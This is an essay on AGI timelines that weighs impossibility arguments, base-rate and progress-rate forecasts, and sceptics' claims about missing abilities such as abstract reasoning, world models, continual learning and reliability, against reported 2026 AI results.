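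The University at Buffalo summarises the argument as two premises. The first is that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system. The second is that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer.

A system is complex, in the sense used here, if its parts and their interactions change as it runs and it keeps responding to its surroundings. By contrast, a few equations predict the positions of the planets far ahead, because the planets and the forces between them stay much the same. Because a complex system keeps changing, its past is not a representative sample of its future. Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning therefore fails on complex systems, as hand-written equations do, since a model trained on examples works only if new cases resemble the old ones.

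In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, which makes AGI extremely difficult rather than logically impossible. Rapaport objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that the book shows at most that perfect models of the brain are out of reach in practice with current mathematics. AI now produces new mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes result, but nothing so far resembles the revolution Smith describes.

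The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a machine must model the brain to equal it. Rapaport objects that a machine could do what the brain does without working in the same way. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling a grandmaster's brain. So AGI could still arrive even if both stated premises are true, because they rule out an exact copy of the brain but not a machine that performs as well.

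Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument available. An intelligent machine has to deal with complex systems, including economies and people, and no machine can do that if nobody can model those systems. But people deal with these systems without modelling them exactly. A good manager has no equations for her staff and relies on rough expectations that she revises when they fail. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that machines cannot make approximations as good as hers, and the difficulty of exact modelling doesn't establish that.

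Recent results bear more on the unstated premise than on the stated ones. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that an agent built on this OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The agent had no web access and produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in all eight trials. OpenAI released the model nearly a month before announcing the first disproof, so the model's training data could not have included a published one. The agent did original mathematics without any model of a mathematician's brain. But mathematics has fixed rules, so this is weak evidence about work in changing social settings. An AI that could run a business or negotiate for years as well as a skilled person would be much stronger evidence, and an AI that did most cognitive work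 would refute the conclusion. A working simulation of a whole brain would refute the premise about modelling.

### What computing theory may leave out

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, argues from the history of computing that the theory behind computers was always narrower than people assumed. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that imitates a person calculating with pen and paper. It follows instructions to move along a tape and read, write and erase symbols. But mathematicians also invent methods, notice their own mistakes and choose new axioms. In Kirkpatrick's view, engineers built machines around this narrow part of human ingenuity, and some then claimed to have reproduced the rest. On this account, AGI would need a new theory that covers both computers and brains.

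Part of the case rests on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. They imply that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Kirkpatrick holds that computers are confined to a system called second-order arithmetic, and that Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about branching diagrams, cannot be proved in that system. Mathematicians can prove it by switching to a stronger system, such as set theory.

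This argument depends on the claim that computers cannot switch axioms, which is mistaken. A computer's circuits do not determine which axioms its programs reason from. Kirkpatrick accepts that a computer can check a proof in set theory. But a machine that can check proofs can also find them, by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. This would be hopelessly slow, but it would not rely on copying or luck, the two shortcuts that Kirkpatrick rules out. To find hard proofs in a reasonable time, machines need to search more efficiently, and the disproofs of Erdős's conjecture show that they sometimes can. Set theory is also incomplete, so mathematicians who switch to it do not escape Gödel's result.

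The biological argument is more substantial. Artificial neural networks descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in which a neuron either fires or does not, depending on how many inputs it receives. Neuroscientists have since found that dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, also send signals of their own and respond to the order in which inputs arrive. Other brain cells, called glia, influence learning. Researchers who modelled a single neuron needed an artificial network of several hundred nodes. Kirkpatrick therefore compares a neuron to a whole microchip rather than to a single switch on one.

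These findings greatly increase the computing power needed to copy a brain, but Kirkpatrick's own estimate does not put such a copy centuries away. About 10¹¹ brain cells, each with 10⁷ proteins and ribosomes performing 100 operations a second, give a total of 10²⁰ operations a second. Kirkpatrick treats this as a minimum and suggests that emulating a brain may require a computer capable of 10²⁴ operations a second, which is expected around 2040.

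A separate estimate for the fatty molecules in cell membranes comes to 10²⁵, which would be too much even for that machine. But it assumes each cell has a surface of 2,000 square millimetres, which would give the cells of one brain a combined surface of 200 square kilometres. If the unit should be square micrometres, the total falls to 10¹⁹ and the 2040 estimate still holds. Even with fast enough hardware, engineers would still need to know what to run on it. Kirkpatrick thinks they need a theory that unites thought with bodily movement, and gives no date for one.

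Most of this concerns faithful copying, which Kirkpatrick calls "biologically loyal AI". One example is a cluster of about 30 neurons that helps a lobster grind its food. Kirkpatrick argues that a silicon chip cannot fully imitate the cluster because a chip cannot chew. That is true, but chewing is not cognitive work. Kirkpatrick also describes an experiment in which researchers linked a living neuron from this cluster to a simulated one. The system compensated for the artificial part and worked as usefully as before. The circuit was tiny, but the result suggests that a nervous system can keep its function when some of its parts are only approximations.

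The biological argument matters most if AI needs the missing details to gain some ability it still lacks. Kirkpatrick cites failures at multiplication and abstract reasoning, but those tests were published in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now far out of date. Kirkpatrick would have strong support if AI stopped improving at some kind of cognitive work despite much more computing power and better training, then improved once engineers added realistic dendrites or glia. If systems built from simplified neurons on ordinary chips came to do most cognitive work as well as people, the differences between computers and brains would remain but would not be a barrier to AGI.

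## How base rates and rates of progress give dates centuries away

A forecaster can think AGI is achievable and still expect it to take centuries. Three simple calculations lead to such dates, based on how long researchers have tried without success, how much progress they have made, and how many things still have to go right. Each calculation is short enough for a reader to see which assumption produces the late date.

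### Seventy years without success

AI researchers usually date the start of their field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she learns only how much labour and computing power has gone into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI. The probability she should give to AGI in the years ahead is a kind of base rate, an estimate that starts from how often similar projects have succeeded.

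Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the model treats each calendar year as one attempt, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. That chance is unknown, so each failure is a sign that it is small. If the estimated chance was 1/k in the first year, it is 1/(k + n) after n failures. With k = 2, this is the rule Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

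After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is 1 − 1/(n + k), or (n + k − 1)/(n + k). For the year after that, it is (n + k)/(n + k + 1). The chance of m more failures in a row is the product of m such fractions. Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves

(n + k − 1)/(n + m + k − 1).

This equals one half when m = n + k − 1, which is the median wait. From 1956 to 2026, n is 70.

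| Chance of AGI in the first year | Median wait from 2026 | Median date | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 71 years | 2097 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 169 years | 2195 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 369 years | 2395 | 17% |

Laplace's value of 1 in 2 is far too high for a research project, since it implies that the Dartmouth group had an even chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore looked for a lower value in the records of comparable efforts. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he draws a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 from it. Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 of the notable unsolved conjectures each year, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 170. Inventions that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1 in 130.

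He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle, and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak. Yet this input affects the result most. With k = 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, and the median wait was already 299 years in 1956, before any attempts had failed. So most of the wait comes from a guess about how hard the problem looked at the start, and people who expect a long wait because researchers have tried for seventy years are relying on the smaller factor.

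Starting the count earlier makes little difference either. People have arguably tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting from then would add almost 7,000 years of failure. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, they amount to 139 to 220 modern years, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to about 3%.

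A median of 369 years also implies more precision than the model has. The same formula gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2067 and a 10% chance that it arrives after the year 5300. A forecaster who uses this model has almost no idea when AGI will come, so "about four centuries" is a misleading summary.

### Counting researchers and computing power

The calendar version gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in researchers' total years of work as one attempt. If a field grows at a steady rate, the number of attempts per year stays constant, so the result differs from the calendar version only if AI has grown unusually fast.

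The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades, while American research effort as a whole grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many attempts as a typical year of research, since ln 1.11/ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5. The 70 years since Dartmouth then count as about 174. With k = 300, the median wait is 174 + 299 = 473 attempts, which would take about 190 years instead of 369. But the field would have to keep growing by 11% a year throughout, which would multiply the number of researchers by more than 400 million, and the wait lengthens once growth slows.

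The chances are higher still when Davidson counts attempts by computing power, with each 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single system as one attempt. He starts with what a dollar would have bought in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that cost about $4.6 million to train. Computing also became about 10¹¹ times cheaper over that period, so this maximum grew by a factor of nearly 5 × 10¹⁷. In his faster scenario, it grows by another factor of 2 million by 2036. Those 16 years would contain more than a third as many attempts as the previous 64.

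His slower scenario assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that, so the scenario was out of date within two years.

Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers and 15% when he counts computing power. With his most optimistic inputs, including a start date of 2000, they are 12%, 25% and 28%. Combining the three counts, and giving an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, he gets 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%). Counting researchers or computing power instead of years makes AGI much more likely in the near term, but his combined estimate still puts the median date after 2100.

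A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors* calls the approach "useless", arguing that AGI research had no clear first trial and that no sensible probability could be assigned to one. AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, because so much had to come before it. Davidson answers a similar objection with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero and rises, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. For that comparison, he gives both models the same chance of success in the first century. This is a good answer about how the yearly chance changes over time, but it doesn't resolve the critic's doubt about where the starting probability comes from.

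### How much of the distance AI has covered

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research until 1993, based his estimate in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) on the field's progress instead of its failures. He asked a few veterans at a conference how far their area had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

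If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/f years, or 200 years at 10% and 400 years at 5%. Twenty of those years had passed by 2012, so 180 to 380 remained, and human-level AI would arrive between 2192 and 2392. Hanson put it more loosely, as "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

Hanson kept asking people until 2017, and their answers varied widely. Claire Cardie said that language processing had come 20% of the way to human ability in 20 years, which would leave 80 more at that rate. Aaron Dollar said that robotic grasping had come less than 1%, which would leave nearly 2,000. Boi Faltings said that his field, solving puzzles with many constraints, had passed human ability before the 20 years began. If each field advanced separately, the slowest would determine when AI became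 general, and that would be even later than Hanson estimated. But a single method can advance many fields at once, as deep learning did for vision, speech and translation.

The weak point is the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose a field covered 10% of the distance between 1992 and 2012, and its pace then began to double every ten years. The remaining 90% would take about 38 years instead of 180. If the field had covered only 5%, the rest would take about 48 years instead of 380. The arrival dates would be 2050 and 2060, even though progress up to 2012 was no faster than in the constant-pace case. Halving the estimate of past progress therefore delays arrival by about ten years, compared with 200 at a constant pace.

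Some of the people Hanson asked had noticed their fields speeding up. An early summary, AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, found only one respondent who had seen acceleration. By 2016, Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault had reported acceleration over the previous five years, Kautz in language and Legault in robotics. AI Impacts' later *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* found that 44% of those who answered Hanson's question about pace reported acceleration, as did 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. A few of Hanson's respondents thought progress had slowed, including Francesca Rossi for constraint reasoning.

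AI Impacts also applied Hanson's arithmetic to the 2016 survey. The calculation gave 2056 using all respondents' answers, and 2162 using only the answers of people with at least 20 years in their subfield. Newer researchers may have reported faster progress because they had seen only the fast recent years.

In surveys from the same period, AI researchers who simply named a date expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that Hanson's small sample might have contained too many slow fields or too many people who were hard to impress. Another possible explanation is that people who name a date allow for acceleration they expect but have not yet seen.

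Progress since 2016 makes the assumption of a constant pace hard to defend, at least for language. Kautz estimated that year that language processing had covered 10% of the distance in 20 years. At that rate it would have reached 15% by 2026. By early 2026, language models had written most of the RAND study by Sarma and colleagues, with people directing and checking them. No one can measure the "distance" exactly, but 15% seems much too low for a system that can do that. Hanson's method might still work for fields that have moved more slowly, such as robotic grasping.

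### Ten conditions multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for a contest on the probability of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They divided this outcome into ten conditions and estimated the chance of meeting each one by 2043, assuming the previous ones had been met.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
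| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
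| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. The first five conditions, on technology and industry, have a joint probability of 1.1%, and the last five have a joint probability of 38%. Multiplying ten probabilities pulls the result down strongly. Someone who thought each condition 91% likely would end up with about 39%. The result is not always tiny, though, since the same framework gives 41% by 2100.

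Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes the earlier conditions have been met. This is hard to do in practice because people tend to judge each condition from the world as it is today. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to develop, and each of five technical conditions has a 90% chance of being met in the easy case and 10% in the hard case. Viewed from today, each condition has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. But the chance of meeting all five is about 30%, because the easy case alone contributes 0.5 × 0.9⁵. Learning that the first condition had been met should raise the estimate for the second from 50% to 82%.

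Davidson found the same problem in a version of his own model. If three independent requirements for AGI remain unmet after 64 years, and each follows Laplace's rule, the chance of meeting all three by 2036 is 0.8%. The chance is the same if there were originally 1,000 requirements and researchers have already met 997 of them. Because the model treats the requirements as independent, the 997 successes give no reason to expect the last three to be easier, which is plainly wrong for a field whose problems have so much in common.

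Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for such links, but a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their paper doubted that they had succeeded. To the commenter, the 60% for algorithms already seemed to cover the many ways complicated projects go wrong, and later conditions appeared to count some of the same failures again. Elsewhere in that discussion, one of the pair defended the treatment of the later conditions. If training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, that AGI cannot help build the computers it will train on, and only its less capable predecessors can. The reply is correct, but it supports their estimate less the more useful those predecessors become.

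The last five conditions also depend on the first five. A 30% chance that war derails progress may be reasonable over 20 years, but there is less time for a war if the technology is ready after ten years. If the risk of each disruption is spread evenly over the 20 years, the chance of avoiding all five for ten years is the square root of 38%, or about 61%.

Two of the technical conditions look different in 2026. Researchers have not yet shown that they have the algorithms for everything people do, but the 60% estimate now seems low after a year in which specialists argued over whether AGI had already arrived. Running costs have changed more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human-level AGI would have cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023, so the cost had to fall by a factor of 40,000, or halve every 16 months for 20 years.

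In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from GPT-5. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 an hour, which would cost $3.60. Reading long documents or running several copies at once costs more, but for work that such a model can do, $25 an hour is no longer far off. The estimate of $1 million could still be right if the human abilities that models lack require vastly larger models, but it would be far too high if better training can give those abilities to models of roughly the present size.

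Even if the first three conditions were certain to be met, the result would rise only to about 10%, because the requirements for robots and for more chips and power would remain, as would the five possible disruptions. Much of the low estimate therefore comes from the contest's demanding definition. AI that did most cognitive work as well as people would count as AGI in the ordinary sense, even without robots or a massive growth in chips and power. Removing those two requirements raises the original estimate from 0.4% to 1.4%, and treating the first three conditions as certain as well raises it to 38%.

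### From a starting point to a forecast

A base rate is a prior, meaning what a forecaster should believe before examining the technology itself. Davidson therefore excludes AI's achievements, AI researchers' opinions and any estimate of how close AGI is. His formula treats 2026 as one more year of failure, just like 1957, even though OpenAI used AI in September 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. He presents these figures as a starting point to adjust using other evidence.

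With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the formula gives a 5/374, or 1.3%, chance of AGI in the five years after 2026. Ord's Forethought essay gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, which is a different and probably harder milestone. Expressed as odds, these are 1 to 74 and 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a forecaster needs evidence about 18 times as likely to appear if AGI arrives within five years as if it doesn't. Someone who started from Laplace's first-year chance of 1 in 2 would need evidence only about 3.6 times as likely.

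Forecasters disagree about whether they have evidence that strong. One would expect rapid progress in mathematics and programming shortly before AGI, but it could also occur if AGI were far off, since AI mastered chess decades ago without becoming general. In 2021 Davidson had reason to lower his near-term estimates, because AI was nowhere near writing a novel, conducting scientific research or running a company. That reason is weaker now that AI has produced original mathematics, though AI is still nowhere near running a company.

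Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which observations should count against a long timeline. Their choices include AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. In March 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would manage software tasks of more than 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, by the end of the year. That would come close to the first observation, although her measure requires the AI to succeed only half the time.

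## The case for decades: abilities that AI systems lack

Unlike arguments from base rates, the doubts of several well-known researchers rest on what AI can and cannot do. They argue that today's systems lack an ability that general intelligence requires, and that making the same systems bigger will not supply it. This argument leads to a late date only if researchers will also need decades to find what is missing.

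### Abstract reasoning

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, so sceptics have long suspected that it only rearranges what people have already written. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence. The Decoder reports that he likens skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. On this view, a model that passes a law exam is relying on methods that people have already worked out.

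Unsolved problems are a good test of this view because nobody has written the answers down. By July 2026 the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as the company mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture holds that if a network has no single link whose loss would split it, then it contains a collection of loops that together run along each link exactly twice. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed in September. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Because a mathematician took part, that proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, but none of the three results could have come from retrieving a known answer.

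Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, accepts that language models are good at mathematics and programming. He attributes this to the predictable sequences in those subjects, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report of his talk in Seoul that October. But predictability does not easily explain a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. A better explanation is that a computer can check mathematics, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from which attempts succeed. If that is the reason, the success may not carry over to work that nobody can check quickly.

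The organisers of the ARC-AGI tests draw a different line, between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports their view that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them. Their next test, due in early 2027, is about this "invention gap". Long proofs usually need some new ideas, so the two abilities are hard to separate. But in all three cases people had posed the question, in two of them long before computers existed or could help. AI therefore no longer lacks the ability to reason towards a stated goal, at least in mathematics. Nobody has yet shown that AI is as good at deciding which questions are worth asking. If an AI framed a concept or conjecture by itself and mathematicians then built a field around it, that would settle this too.

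### Unfamiliar situations without instructions

Chollet's group, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a finished skill matters less than how much experience it took to learn. The group's third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is told neither the rules nor the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

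The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models rely on memorisation and retrieval, so a game unlike any other leaves them lost, whereas "a human is never lost". The early results supported this explanation. The best model scored 0.51% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Six months after the launch, the scores no longer fitted his explanation.

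| Results in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in what the model remembers. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider's features, it also keeps its reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But people can remember what they were thinking without writing a note after every move, so the second column is arguably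 closer to how the human players worked.

Part of the early failure was therefore due to memory, not reasoning. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July just by letting the model keep its reasoning and compress its history. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, without changing their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They had the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan moves.

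GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. The system still costs much more than human players. Its best run cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay for almost 1,500 human attempts at the $12.78 per game that ARC Prize paid its players before bonuses. That cost affects how soon companies could use such a system widely, but Chollet's definition is about efficiency with experience, and by that measure AI has matched people on this test.

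ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas a new employee faces colleagues who change their minds and goals that are still partly undecided. So the gap has closed for small, self-contained worlds but only narrowed for open-ended ones. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. That gives the series of tests a stopping point, although replacing each test once a model passes it can look like an excuse. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months, and if its successor lasts about as long, that point would be much closer.

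### The physical world

LeCun now concentrates on a different gap, the difficulty machines have with the real world compared with language. He left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a $1.03 billion bet against large language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers such models a dead end. In Seoul he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

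His technical argument is about prediction. A language model can assign a probability to each of the perhaps 100,000 word fragments that could come next. Video has too many possible next frames to list. A single grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A model that must predict a single next frame tends to average the possibilities and produce a blur.

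LeCun's remedy is a "world model" that predicts only what matters about the next moment. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder f to turn the present observation x and the next observation y into short summaries. A predictor g then estimates the next summary from the present one and the action a, and training reduces the error

‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖².

The encoder can leave out the fluttering of leaves and keep the position of the car ahead. A machine could then try out several actions inside the model before taking one. An encoder that gives every scene the same summary would have zero error but learn nothing, so designers have to add a rule that keeps the summaries informative. Tech Times reports that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found that current models are still brittle.

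The argument from prediction is weaker than it looks. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, produce sharp images and video without listing the possibilities. The number of possible images is evidently not a barrier, though this doesn't show that the models understand physics. The teenager learning to drive has already spent about 16 years watching things move, so her few hours behind the wheel correspond to only the last stage of a machine's training.

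Language models have also begun to build world models, though not the kind LeCun had in mind. In one maze game, GPT-6 Astra used a sandbox for running code to write a program for finding routes, add rules for combat, model the moving patrols, and write a script that checked its predictions against what it observed. It was predicting the consequences of actions, which is what LeCun asks for, but a grid of coloured cells has none of the friction, hidden objects and sensor noise of a kitchen.

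Evidence from robots is now more mixed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true rate would probably lie between about 51% and 71%. Although that would be poor for a worker, it is surprisingly good for a kind of system that LeCun had described a month earlier as unsuited to the physical world.

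Neither result comes close to a robot that can be useful in an unfamiliar house. A 96% success rate means one failure in 25, so a robot that handled a part every minute would need help more than twice an hour. Factories also keep the parts, lighting and positions much the same from day to day.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for technology that appears to work without people but depends on them (*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*; Brooks, 2026). His main example is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes need a person to confirm this. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a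 door a passenger left open.

Brooks's objection is partly about robots' bodies. He predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers find new kinds of mechanical systems. The car-parts trial does not refute this, because it demonstrated only a narrow task. Thousands of humanoids doing varied handwork in ordinary workplaces before 2036, with no remote operators, would refute it.

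How much this gap delays AGI depends on whether cognitive work needs a body. If it doesn't, Brooks could be right about robots and AGI could still arrive much sooner. LeCun's claim is a bigger challenge to early dates because he thinks reasoning and planning in general depend on a grasp of the physical world. The mathematical proofs count against the strongest version of that claim, but planning a building project or diagnosing a faulty machine would be a fairer test than number theory. LeCun notes that no one has yet built a level 5 self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it. If a system built around a language model achieved either, there would be little evidence left for his claim.

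### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen if they act. People and animals learn all the time from the results of their actions, but a language model does nearly all its learning before release, and its weights then usually stay fixed. An assistant can therefore repeat a mistake days later, unless someone has put a reminder in its instructions.

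One way around this is to let the model keep written records. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on an open model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. When the agent meets an unknown game, it tries a short run of actions to test a guess about the rules. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when its working memory fills up. It never trains its weights on the test games. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Faisal describes a competing approach that won the contest's prize for papers. It kept a complete history of what the model saw and did, which the model could search with code.

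During the nine-hour competition, the model did much of its learning by keeping notes. This may work less well over a career. A good nurse or salesperson learns to notice things that she could not write down, so notes could not pass them on. As notes accumulate, the model also has to find the right one when it needs it. When Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored GPT-5 in 2025, long-term memory was among its worst gaps, and a few hours of puzzle games are little evidence that this gap has closed.

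A system can also change its weights during a task, as AlphaProof does when it trains on variants of a hard problem before returning to the original. But AlphaProof can check each practice proof immediately, while an AI office assistant may not get feedback on whether its advice was good for months, if ever. Retraining a network on a few recent experiences can also make it worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

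The gap has therefore narrowed for hours-long tasks with clear feedback but mostly remains for jobs that last months. An employer could measure it by putting an AI to work for half a year, then comparing its work with that of a fresh copy that had only read the written procedures. A human employee with six months' experience would usually outperform a new hire easily in the same test. If the experienced AI won by a similar margin across many kinds of work, Sutton's objection would be much weaker.

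### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, says that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. He repeated this at a conference in Dubai in December 2026, as Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports. Deep understanding is hard to test except through a system's behaviour, and a system that lacks it should fail erratically. For example, in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its extra reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with reasoning set to low. With the provider's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so some of this erratic behaviour disappeared once the model could remember its own reasoning.

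Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate, and h is its time horizon at 50% success. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h).

Cotra put the h of the best model in February 2026 at about 12 hours on software tasks. By this formula, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer who could tolerate no more than one failure in a hundred would have very little use for it without someone checking its work. Marcus's complaint is therefore compatible with impressive headline results.

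By the same formula, the problem may not last for decades. For 99% success on a task that takes a working day of eight hours, h would have to reach about 550 hours, which is 46 times the February figure, or five and a half doublings. Since 2019 h has doubled roughly twice a year, and at that rate it would get there around the end of 2028. The estimate is fragile, since the February measurement was very uncertain and errors may not come at a constant rate. The trend also describes software, where tests expose many mistakes, while in law or medicine a wrong answer can go unnoticed. Still, a sceptic who expects unreliability to hold AI back until 2050 needs a reason to think the trend will break.

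In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing long, bug-free programs from a non-expert's description and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Losing the bet would be good evidence against Marcus's view, though winning it would show little about what AI will be able to do in the 2030s.

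### From a missing ability to a date

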